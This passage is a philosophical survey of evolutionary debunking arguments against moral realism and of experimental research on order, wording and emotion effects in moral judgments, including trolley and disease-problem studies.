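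Neither logic nor learning more about the world solves the problem. Logic can show that you can't consistently believe both that your own children matter more than strangers and that everyone matters equally, but not which belief to give up. Learning more about the world isn't enough because you still need some view about which facts matter. The situation is like that of the witnesses whose agreement was no evidence against Smith because they were only guessing.

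This part of Street's argument is hard to fault, but it works only if the values people start with are almost entirely unreliable. If some were even slightly more reliable than guesses, people could use them to correct their other values, as weak foundationalists hope.

Ross would also say that reflection can do more than compare values with each other. He thought that a person who reflects on promises can come to see that they are binding, not just that this belief fits with her others. Street would ask how human beings came to have this ability if seeing moral truths did not help their ancestors survive and reproduce.

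### Whether natural selection favoured moral insight

Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks. On this view, which Street calls the tracking account, our ancestors survived and reproduced more successfully because they could recognize moral truths.

Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis because what she calls the adaptive link account is a better one. On that account, moral judgments helped our ancestors by making them behave in useful ways, whether or not the judgments were true. A reflex makes you pull your hand away from a hot pan. Similarly, thinking you ought to return a favour makes you more likely to return it, and people who return favours tend to get more help.

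The adaptive link account is simpler, since it doesn't need any moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a predator obviously helps you avoid being eaten, but failing to notice an independent moral truth can't physically harm you in this way, so the realist has to explain why knowing it would have helped our ancestors. Many truths would have been useless to them, such as truths about the presence of very low-frequency electromagnetic waves.

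Street's account also explains more than the tracking account does. It explains why people favour their own group, which the tracking account can't do if favouring one's own group is wrong. It can also explain why nobody judges that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. The tracking account implies only that such a judgment would be false, which we already believed.

A realist could say that moral insight is a by-product of other abilities. Natural selection presumably didn't favour an aptitude for astrophysics, but it did favour abilities that make astrophysics possible. Street replies that detecting independent moral truths would take a highly specialized ability, which is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. This reply is persuasive if moral insight is a separate faculty, but less so against Sidgwick or Ross, who thought people use the same power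 of reason in ethics as in mathematics.

Naturalists such as Boyd have another option, because they think moral facts are ordinary facts, which our ancestors may well have needed to know. Sterelny and Fraser argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it, and that true moral beliefs are a "fuel for success" in dealing with other people. They stress that this only partly vindicates moral thinking.

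Street replies that somebody still has to work out which ordinary facts are the moral ones. A gang may cooperate extremely well, and we need a moral judgment to decide whether its cooperation is the right kind. Naturalists usually try to make such judgments fit with each other and with science, so they rely on judgments whose origins Street has questioned.

The dispute continues. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson replies to Street's criticism of the Cornell realists, a group of naturalists that includes Boyd. Clarke-Doane (2026) objects to Williamson's book on the grounds that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. This objection would apply even if Williamson's reply to Street succeeded.

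Street herself concludes that we should give up realism, not that we have no moral knowledge.

### Explaining the match with a third factor

Some realists have stood by their beliefs. Thomas Nagel reversed Street's argument, reasoning that since moral realism is true, the Darwinian account of moral judgment must be false. Ronald Dworkin was willing to attribute the match between our moral judgments and the moral truth to luck. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, compares this to telling an optometrist, "I grant that I'm colour-blind, but luckily I got this colour right."

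Enoch tried to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He assumes that survival is generally good. Creatures that value survival are more likely to do what keeps them alive, so natural selection favours valuing it. If survival really is good, selection has led us to a true belief, though not because the belief was true. Two clocks can likewise agree because somebody set them both, although neither affects the other.

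Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because a third thing connects our beliefs with the moral truth. If it works, Street's dilemma leaves out an option, since natural selection can push people towards moral truths without tracking them. Reflection can then start from some true beliefs. For example, someone who knows that survival is good for herself and her family can ask why it should be any less good for outsiders.

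Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives an argument of this type. If pain is bad, natural selection led us towards the truth when it made us think so. If pain isn't bad, our values are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever had caused them. Skarsaune concludes that the Darwinian dilemma creates no new problem for realists either way. But as Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality*, this argument can defend the belief that pain is bad only if we already assume that it is.

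All third-factor explanations rely on an assumption of this kind. Darwin suggested that if people had lived as hive bees do, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. A philosopher in that society could say that killing fertile daughters is good, that natural selection led her people to believe this, and that selection therefore led them to the truth. Enoch can reply that her first premise is false. He is surely right, but she can say the same about his premise, and we can't tell from the structure of the two explanations which is correct.

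The reply may have a further drawback. Klenk (2017) argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that one version of it, due to Andrew Moon, works only if we accept externalism about defeaters. This is roughly the view that whether a discovery undermines your belief can depend on facts you aren't aware of, such as whether the belief came from a reliable source. An externalist can say that the discovery about evolution undermines the bee philosopher's beliefs but not ours. But that gives little help to someone who wants to find out by reflecting whether her own beliefs are undermined.

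### Whether evolution is evidence of a mistake

Vavova distinguishes two ways of making someone doubt that a wall is green. An optometrist might report that tests suggest you are colour-blind, and you can't answer this by insisting that the wall is green. A sceptic might point out that all your senses could be deceiving you. This only raises a possibility, whereas the optometrist had to produce evidence.

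Anyone who uses evolution to cast doubt on moral beliefs in particular should argue like the optometrist, but Vavova thinks Street sometimes argues more like a sceptic. When Street says that our values are unlikely to be correct because we could have had so many others, her argument doesn't depend on evolution. We could say the same about all our beliefs, since there are many possible sets of those too.

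In a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova asks what it would take for evolution to be evidence of error. Showing that natural selection favours fitness instead of truth isn't enough, because that applies equally to our beliefs about tigers. We trust those because the true beliefs about tigers are mostly also the useful ones. So a critic of moral beliefs needs a further premise, which Vavova calls Gap, that the true moral beliefs and the useful ones differ.

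Most people accept Gap. Having as many children as possible might spread your genes, but you have no duty to do it. As Vavova points out, though, saying so means making a moral judgment. She concludes that the critic faces a dilemma:

- If we may rely on some moral beliefs, we can start from the badness of pain and the goodness of survival, notice that selection led us to believe in these, and use them to correct other beliefs.
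- If we may not rely on any, then for all we know morality just is about survival and reproduction. We then have no reason to accept Gap, and so no evidence that natural selection led us astray.

One objection is that you can know a method is unreliable without knowing anything about its subject. Suppose you try to identify the nineteenth president of the United States by drawing one of forty-five names from a hat. Even if you know nothing about American politics, you can tell that you will probably be wrong. Vavova replies that you do know something relevant, which is that the name you draw has no connection with who was president. Assuming that usefulness likewise has no connection with moral truth would beg the question.

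Realists believe that moral truths are independent of our attitudes, but they can still use this reply, because independence doesn't imply a mismatch. A good thermometer measures a room's temperature accurately even though the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer.

It is less clear that you need evidence of a mismatch before you should worry. Suppose a salesman tells you that a car is reliable, and you then learn that he says whatever will sell the car. You have no evidence that what he said is false, but his word no longer gives you a reason to believe it. Vavova could answer that you know the truth about used cars often doesn't sell them. That seems right about cars. But if you knew nothing about cars or selling, it would be odd to keep trusting him just because you couldn't tell how often he was wrong.

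Vavova doesn't claim to have shown that moral beliefs are reliable. If we may trust our moral beliefs until we have good reason to doubt them, the argument from evolution fails to provide such a reason. But someone who thinks we need a positive reason to trust moral intuitions before relying on them still won't have one. Kauppinen and Hirvelä agree with Vavova that evolution alone is unlikely to justify doubting moral intuitions wholesale, but they think this defence works less well against the experimental findings, because it is much less controversial that the details that sway people are irrelevant.

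### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

Singer has more recently defended the middle position that evolution discredits most common moral intuitions but not the principle behind utilitarianism. This position is meant to settle the conflict between pursuing one's own greatest good and pursuing everyone's, which Sidgwick thought nobody could resolve (Hauskeller, 2015).

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that the conflict between self-interest and impartiality can be resolved in favour of impartiality. Evolution easily explains why we care more about ourselves and our relatives, so we should distrust the feeling that this is justified. It doesn't explain why anyone thinks a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They suggest that people grasp this principle by reason. Natural selection favoured reasoning because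 it is generally useful, and creatures who can reason may also discover truths that don't help them survive. They also find support for the principle in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism.

If they are right, reflection can rely on at least one principle that evolution did not shape. But Kahane argues that this principle would be useless by itself, because it requires us to give everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, we need other beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection. Street points out that a creature that enjoyed injuries such as broken bones would have been unlikely to leave many descendants.

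If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Kahane suggests that some ideas about the good life would survive, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God, but these are not the ideas Singer wants to promote.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend the claim that pain is bad by saying that it also seems true on rational reflection. They could instead borrow Enoch's strategy and assume that pain is bad, or give up realism. Kahane argues that people who favour their own children can do all of these things too. Many of them think that their special duties to their children survive careful reflection, and they may assume that they have such duties if utilitarians may assume that pain is bad. This seems a serious problem for any attempt to use evolution against only one side of a moral dispute.

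Crisp (2025) returns to the argument and points out that natural selection should favour people who care mostly about their relatives, with some bias towards themselves, rather than pure egoists or purely impartial people. A rational egoist can therefore use the same defence as the utilitarian. A belief also does not become doubtful just because it is useful. Being able to add is useful, but that does not lead people to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

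But Crisp has become more sympathetic to their conclusion. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants willingly give up their own good for others and don't care who benefits. He doubts the first group's rationality more than the second's. He also thinks it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness overall. These judgments are plausible, but the last one assumes that happiness is good, and Kahane's argument applies to that assumption too.

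Crisp thinks that when equally competent philosophers disagree, they should suspend judgment about who is right, even if their own positions still seem true to them. This view is close to Sidgwick's test of agreement, and it would leave impartial benevolence in doubt whether or not evolution discredits it.

### The comparison with mathematics

The philosophers Paul Benacerraf, in 1973, and Hartry Field, in 1989, had raised a similar problem about mathematics. Mathematical realists think that numbers exist independently of us. But numbers don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how anyone could find out about them. Field asked for an explanation of why the mathematical claims that mathematicians accept are nearly always true. He thought that if we could not explain this even in principle, we would have reason to doubt our mathematical beliefs.

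One can likewise ask why the moral claims that careful people accept tend to be true. This question is a good way to test whether ethics has a special problem, although it isn't the optometrist's kind of challenge, because it doesn't mention evolution.

Evolution may appear to solve the problem for mathematics, because natural selection seems to favour true beliefs about numbers. Suppose one of your ancestors sees one lion go behind a bush and another go behind a second bush. If she thinks that one and one make none, she may go there to pick berries and be killed before she has children.

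Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that this confuses arithmetic with logic. If there is exactly one lion behind the first bush, exactly one behind the second, and no lion behind both, then there are exactly two lions behind the bushes. This is the fact that matters to your ancestor, and logicians can express it using only words like "some", "all", "not" and "the same as", without referring to numbers. It would be true, and just as important to survival, even if numbers didn't exist. So arithmetic could have been useful without being true, just as Street thinks moral beliefs could.

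Another reply is that we have better reasons to believe in mathematics, because physics depends on it. Clarke-Doane thinks this kind of reply confuses justification with reliability. The success of physics may justify mathematical beliefs, but it doesn't explain how people came to have beliefs that match the facts about numbers.

Clarke-Doane argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that evolution challenges mathematical realism as much as it challenges moral realism. This gives moral realists a reasonable defence, because most people will suspect an argument that would also make us doubt elementary arithmetic. But a critic can accept the comparison and give up realism about both subjects.

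Clarke-Doane thinks much depends on whether information can undermine a whole class of beliefs without giving us reason to think they could easily have been false. Beliefs could easily have been false if the facts, or our opinions about them, could easily have been different. Most realists think the basic moral truths could not have been different. If natural selection made it almost inevitable that people would think pain is bad, our opinion could not easily have been different either. So if pain is bad, evolution makes our belief more secure. But this conclusion depends on pain being bad, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether it is.

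There is also an explanation of the match in mathematics that works less well in ethics. Euclid assumed that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it. This holds on a flat plane but fails on some curved surfaces. A mathematician who chose a different rule would be describing a different kind of space, not making a mistake. If much of mathematics is like this, as Clarke-Doane thinks, it isn't surprising that mathematicians are usually right, because almost any consistent theory is true of something.

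If every consistent moral code were likewise true of its own kind of rightness, you would still have to decide whether to stay with the dog. Knowing that leaving is wrong in one sense and right in another wouldn't help, because you would need to know which sense to act on. So even if ethics and mathematics face the same challenge, mathematicians may have an answer that moral realists can't use.

### Whether perception fares better

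One reason to trust perception is that true beliefs about cliffs and bears are usually useful, but we learned this through perception itself, by looking at cliffs and bears and by studying how eyes work. Kahane reports that defenders of third-factor explanations use this point. If we may not assume that survival is good when we ask whether our moral beliefs are reliable, then arguably we may not assume that there are cliffs when we ask whether our eyesight is reliable, and we would have to doubt nearly everything.

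This is a good reply to the complaint that Enoch argues in a circle, because everyone has to at some point. But the circle is more informative for perception, because explaining why it helped our ancestors to see cliffs requires mentioning cliffs, while Street can explain why it helped them to value survival without mentioning that survival is good.

Observations can also show that other observations were wrong. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a set of labelled colour cards can reveal that someone is colour-blind. These checks rely on perception, but a person can still fail them. Moral beliefs can conflict too, and people sometimes give one up as a result. However, the society that kills its fertile daughters might never encounter such a conflict. If its members were equally wrong about where the cliffs were, they would discover their mistake when people fell.

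A moral realist can answer that these differences matter only if facts must cause our beliefs or correct them when they are wrong. If Clarke-Doane is right about the lions, facts about numbers do neither, and few people would give up arithmetic for that reason. But mathematicians from different societies agree about simple sums, whereas Enoch and the bee philosopher would have to settle their disagreement by reflection alone.

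## What experiments show about reflective moral judgment

Psychologists can test whether people's moral verdicts stay the same when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question. If you would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under another, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Psychologists can't count how often careful reflection arrives at a moral truth, because nobody has an agreed list of moral truths.

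### Order and wording

Most of these experiments use trolley cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) ran some of the earliest, reported in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. People were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when asked about saving the five workmen than when asked about killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die. The order of the dilemmas also changed the answers in one series but had no major effect in two others.

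In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) gave people five trolley dilemmas, starting with either the most or the least acceptable action. When the most acceptable came first, 32 per cent said that the man in the story shouldn't turn the trolley, compared with 68 per cent when the least acceptable came first. Order made hardly any difference to judgments about pushing a man off a footbridge, which 76 per cent rejected in one order and 80 per cent in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues explain this by proposing that order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only immediately after a dilemma in which they rejected the proposed act.

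Each group had only 25 people, so the exact percentages may be quite inaccurate, but larger studies have found a similar asymmetry. Perhaps people are trying to be consistent. If you have just said that nobody may push the man, it may feel awkward to approve of killing someone with a switch. Adjusting one judgment to fit another in this way would be a small part of the reasoning that reflective equilibrium recommends, and its outcome would depend on which case you heard first.

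### Testing philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers think about such cases for a living. They asked about trolley cases, about harming someone and failing to help, and about equally reckless people whose actions happen to turn out differently.

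The order in which philosophers read the cases also seemed to affect their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who read the other cases first. This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because people who revise their principles to fit their judgments could end up with a different principle depending on which cases they happened to read first.

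The follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether philosophers could resist bias when encouraged to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

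All participants rated two trolley cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. One involved the switch. In the other, the agent either pushed a man in front of the trolley or dropped him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. For example, if a disease will otherwise kill 800 people, one programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", though the outcomes were the same.

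| Answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching are equally good or bad | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Dropping and switching are equally good or bad | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |
| Philosophers choose the risky programme | "Saved": 32% | "Die": 79% |
| Non-philosophers choose the risky programme | "Saved": 43% | "Die": 83% |

Philosophers were no steadier than the others, and neither were people who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

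People told to reflect took about twice as long, and only 39 per cent of them rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54 per cent of those who received no instruction. Reflection therefore changed their judgments, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The compulsory pause was only fifteen seconds, and someone who has worked on the problem for years may be harder to influence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles helped make the trolley problem famous, would change her judgment because of the order of two questions.

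The earlier finding that the order of cases affects which principles philosophers endorse did not replicate. In the later study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second. There is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but much weaker evidence that it also affects their principles.

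In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) report a preregistered study that tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one story, Carl can make a noise to divert a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read that he should do it, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. That wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. The framing of the disease problem affected both groups. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups, and the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

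Philosophers may have an advantage in resisting some framings. But Wiegmann acknowledges that the shark result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which framings philosophers would resist.

A comparison with chess suggests why philosophical training might not help much. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes a study in which the order of chess problems affected masters but not grandmasters. Chess players spend years getting quick, clear feedback on thousands of positions. Philosophers get plenty of objections from colleagues, but no evidence as clear as a lost game that a verdict was wrong.

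### How many judgments framing changes

A framing effect can be real even if it changes only a minority of moral judgments. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) tried to estimate how likely a person was to have answered differently under another framing. In one experiment, Nick lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When people judged the lie to a stranger before the lie to a friend, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66 per cent did. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the answer for about 22 per cent of people and made no difference for the other 78 per cent.

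Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to justify beliefs without support from an inference. Demaree-Cotton replied that, averaged over the significant effects in the studies she collected, about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same under a different framing. Some of the judgments came from experts. For instance, 38 per cent of ethicists with doctorates thought that an act and an omission involving a life vest were equally bad when they read about the act first, and 17 per cent when they read about the omission first. Demaree-Cotton suggests that 80 per cent may be good enough for some initial justification, which other evidence could still defeat.

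The figure of 80 per cent is an upper limit. If half of a group approves of an act under each wording, the difference is zero, even though every member could have judged the act differently under the two wordings. To detect such changes, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

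An unchanged answer can still be false. The consistent neo-Nazi would presumably give the same answer under every wording. Outside the laboratory, several framings may also affect a judgment at once. If three framings each left 80 per cent of judgments unchanged, independently of each other, only about 51 per cent would remain unchanged under all three. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility but notes that nobody had studied how different framings combine.

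A much larger analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), came to a less favourable conclusion. It pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, comparing positive wordings such as "lives saved" with negative ones such as "lives lost". In experiments that showed each version to different people, the wording shifted judgments by an average of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced this to 0.22. Most of the scenarios were versions of the disease problem, so the average may not apply to other kinds of moral question.

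McDonald and colleagues criticize Demaree-Cotton for leaving out many studies and for treating a difference between groups as the chance that any one person would change. But their uncorrected effect of 0.50 is about the same size as the 20-point difference that Demaree-Cotton found. It moves approval from roughly 40 to 60 per cent if people's inclination to approve follows a bell curve and about half of them approve. Under the same assumptions, the corrected effect moves approval by only about 9 points.

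The main disagreement is about how unstable a belief can be and still be justified. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, think that even a little instability may be too much when a mistake would be serious, and that people should then support their moral judgments by inference. This is sensible advice about any particular judgment, but it can't apply to all of them if Ewing was right that moral inferences need moral premises, because people would have to trust some premise without a further inference.

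### Whether more careful thought would help

Most participants in these studies answer quickly and have little reason to try hard. Kauppinen argued in 2007 that philosophers care about what competent people would say after thinking a case through, not about such first reactions. He thought the way to find this out was to talk with people, vary the examples and ask for their reasons. Rawls's considered judgments are supposed to be better than snap judgments for similar reasons.

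In *On Second Thought* (2021), Kneer, Colaço and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence, though not with moral cases. In one story, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, but laypeople are divided. Kneer and colleagues made some participants wait 40 seconds, promised others double pay for the right answer, told others they would have to explain their answers, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first to get them thinking analytically.

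The four methods made no detectable difference among the 179 people in the first experiment. In a follow-up with 264 people, the offer of extra pay made people more likely to say that Wanda knows the time, which most philosophers deny. In a third experiment, 385 people were asked whether someone can know something without believing it, and the four methods again made no detectable difference. People who said they enjoyed analytic thinking mostly answered like everyone else.

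These experiments count against the idea that laypeople would agree with philosophers if they slowed down. They are much weaker evidence on whether considered moral judgments are more reliable than quick ones. The participants were online workers earning about 20 or 30 cents, the manipulations were mild, and judging whether someone knows the time is different from judging whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person. Kneer and colleagues also didn't vary irrelevant details to see whether reflection reduced their influence. They cite earlier research in which people who scored higher on tests of reflectiveness were no less sensitive to the order of cases or the print font.

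Instructions to reflect sometimes change people's moral judgments. Kneer and colleagues report that David Pizarro and others found this in 2003, when they asked people for their most rational and objective judgment of acts that cause harm in an unexpected way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also answered differently after reflecting. But their answers were no less sensitive to order and wording, and lower sensitivity is the main sign researchers can look for that reflection has improved answers and not just changed them. Norbert Paulo used worries of this kind to object to reflective equilibrium in a 2020 article.

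Kauppinen could still say that nobody has tested the kind of reflection he has in mind. Kneer and colleagues reply that the more demanding his standard for reflection is, the less likely philosophers are to meet it themselves. That seems right about a philosopher who imagines a case and writes down a verdict the same afternoon, but it is less convincing about a judgment that has survived decades of published criticism.

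### Emotion and the footbridge

Researchers have also studied what produces moral judgments, in addition to how stable they are. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people considering moral dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge, in which the agent harms someone up close, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than cases like the switch. People who approved of the up-close harms also took longer to answer, perhaps because they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

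The scans came from two experiments with nine people each. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the response-time result depended on a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected at once, such as whether to kill an unpleasant boss. These quick rejections made approval look slow by comparison.

Also in 2009, Greene and colleagues compared ways of killing the man on the footbridge. About 31 per cent of people approved of pushing him, but 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. They concluded that people object more when the agent uses his own muscular force, but only if he uses the death as a means. A replication in 45 countries, published in 2022, found the effect of muscular force in every group of cultures studied. It was less clear outside Western countries whether the effect depends on using the death as a means.

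In 2005, Peter Singer used the earlier findings to argue against trusting the footbridge intuition. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so it is not surprising that we evolved a strong emotional aversion to killing this way. Our ancestors had no switches, so they could not have evolved a similar response to killing with one. Singer thought it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago or only in the last two centuries. He concluded that we should disregard the aversion and judge one death to be better than five.

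In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker looked for the best argument that could connect findings like Greene's to this conclusion. Slightly simplified, it is:

1. The intuition that it is wrong to push the man responds to the fact that the harm is up close and personal.
2. That fact makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So we should not rely on it.

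Experiments can support only the first step of Singer's argument. The second step is a moral claim, which Singer reached by thinking about killing, just as his opponents reached theirs. Berker concluded that the brain data give the argument no real support. Learning that a judgment involves emotion gives us no reason to doubt it unless we already have reason to think that emotion misleads people about this subject.

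The trapdoor experiments can cast doubt on people's explanations of their moral judgments, though Berker is right about the scans. Suppose you say it is wrong to push the man because nobody should use a person as a means. Dropping him would also use him as a means, so if dropping him bothers you less, your explanation is at best incomplete. People may even adopt a principle to explain a reaction that has another source. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 60 per cent of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading about pushing, but only 50 per cent did after reading about dropping, although the doctrine treats the two alike. Among philosophers the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

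Their results also make Singer's conclusion harder to support. On the seven-point scale, where higher is worse, participants rated pushing 5.3, dropping 4.5 and switching 3.7. Removing the physical contact therefore accounts for about half of the gap between pushing and switching. Someone who accepts Singer's argument about contact still has to explain why people think dropping a man to his death is worse than diverting a trolley towards him. Participants who had to reflect also rated pushing and dropping as worse than the other participants did. If the objection to these acts were only a quick feeling that reason corrects, one would expect reflection to weaken it.

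### Disgust and clean smells

Some of the most widely reported evidence that feelings distort moral judgment has turned out to be weak. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues published four experiments in which they made people feel disgusted using a bad smell, a filthy desk, a memory or a film clip. Disgusted people judged unrelated acts more harshly, though in most of the experiments this was true mainly of those who paid close attention to their bodily sensations.

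In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.11), and it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Five years later, eleven laboratories repeated a related experiment, which had found in a sample of 57 people that a bitter drink made judgments harsher. With 1,137 participants, the laboratories found no significant effect.

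One study reported that the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments as much as other people's, but Horvath considers this finding highly questionable because experiments of this type have generally failed to replicate. Critics of reflection would do better to cite the effects of changing the order of cases or of describing outcomes with "saved" rather than "die", which researchers have found repeatedly.

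### When a change is a mistake

Even a well-replicated effect shows that moral judgments are unreliable only if the factor that changes them is morally irrelevant. In one experiment, 53 per cent of laypeople said that a man called Jim was obliged to shoot one person to save others, but only 19 per cent said so when the story was about "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent saying so about Jim and 36 per cent about "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that either group made a mistake. You know things about your own character and abilities that you don't know about Jim's, and some of them could affect what you ought to do. Horvath and Wiegmann later tested for the effect with a different case and found no sign of it in either group, so it may not be real.

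The disease problem has prompted a similar defence. In the original version, 600 lives are at stake, and the certain option is described as either "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die". The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people take these to mean at least 200 saved and at least 400 dead. If so, the certain option sounds better under the first wording, and it might be reasonable to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to each wording the same way whenever they see it. But their preferences moved closer to an even split when they had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording. Experts on framing would also presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them as much as it affected other people.

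A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's summary suggested that "killed" might make people think of an intention to kill, which is usually a sign that something is wrong. Wiegmann agreed that this reaction could be a good rule of thumb that misleads people in the shark case.

Most of the experiments also use strange cases with good reasons on both sides. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside ethics in which framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. Rewording a question about whether it is wrong to torture a child probably wouldn't change many people's minds. Ross's theory doesn't depend on verdicts about dilemmas, since he claimed self-evidence only for the basic duties, not for how to weigh them.

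Andow (2018), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested judgments about which features of a case matter. Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that Andow's study found no framing effect on these judgments, and describes the results of Dabbagh's follow-up as good news for intuitionists. Far fewer experiments have tested these judgments than the dozens that have tested verdicts, but these are the judgments Ross's theory depends on.

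The critics also rely on judgments about what is morally relevant. To count a shift in someone's answer as an error, they must assume that the order of two questions makes no moral difference, and neither does whether a sentence says "400 die" or "200 live". Almost everyone accepts this, but no experiment established it. A person who distrusted every moral intuition would have no reason to accept it, and so could not use these experiments to show that any moral judgment was mistaken.
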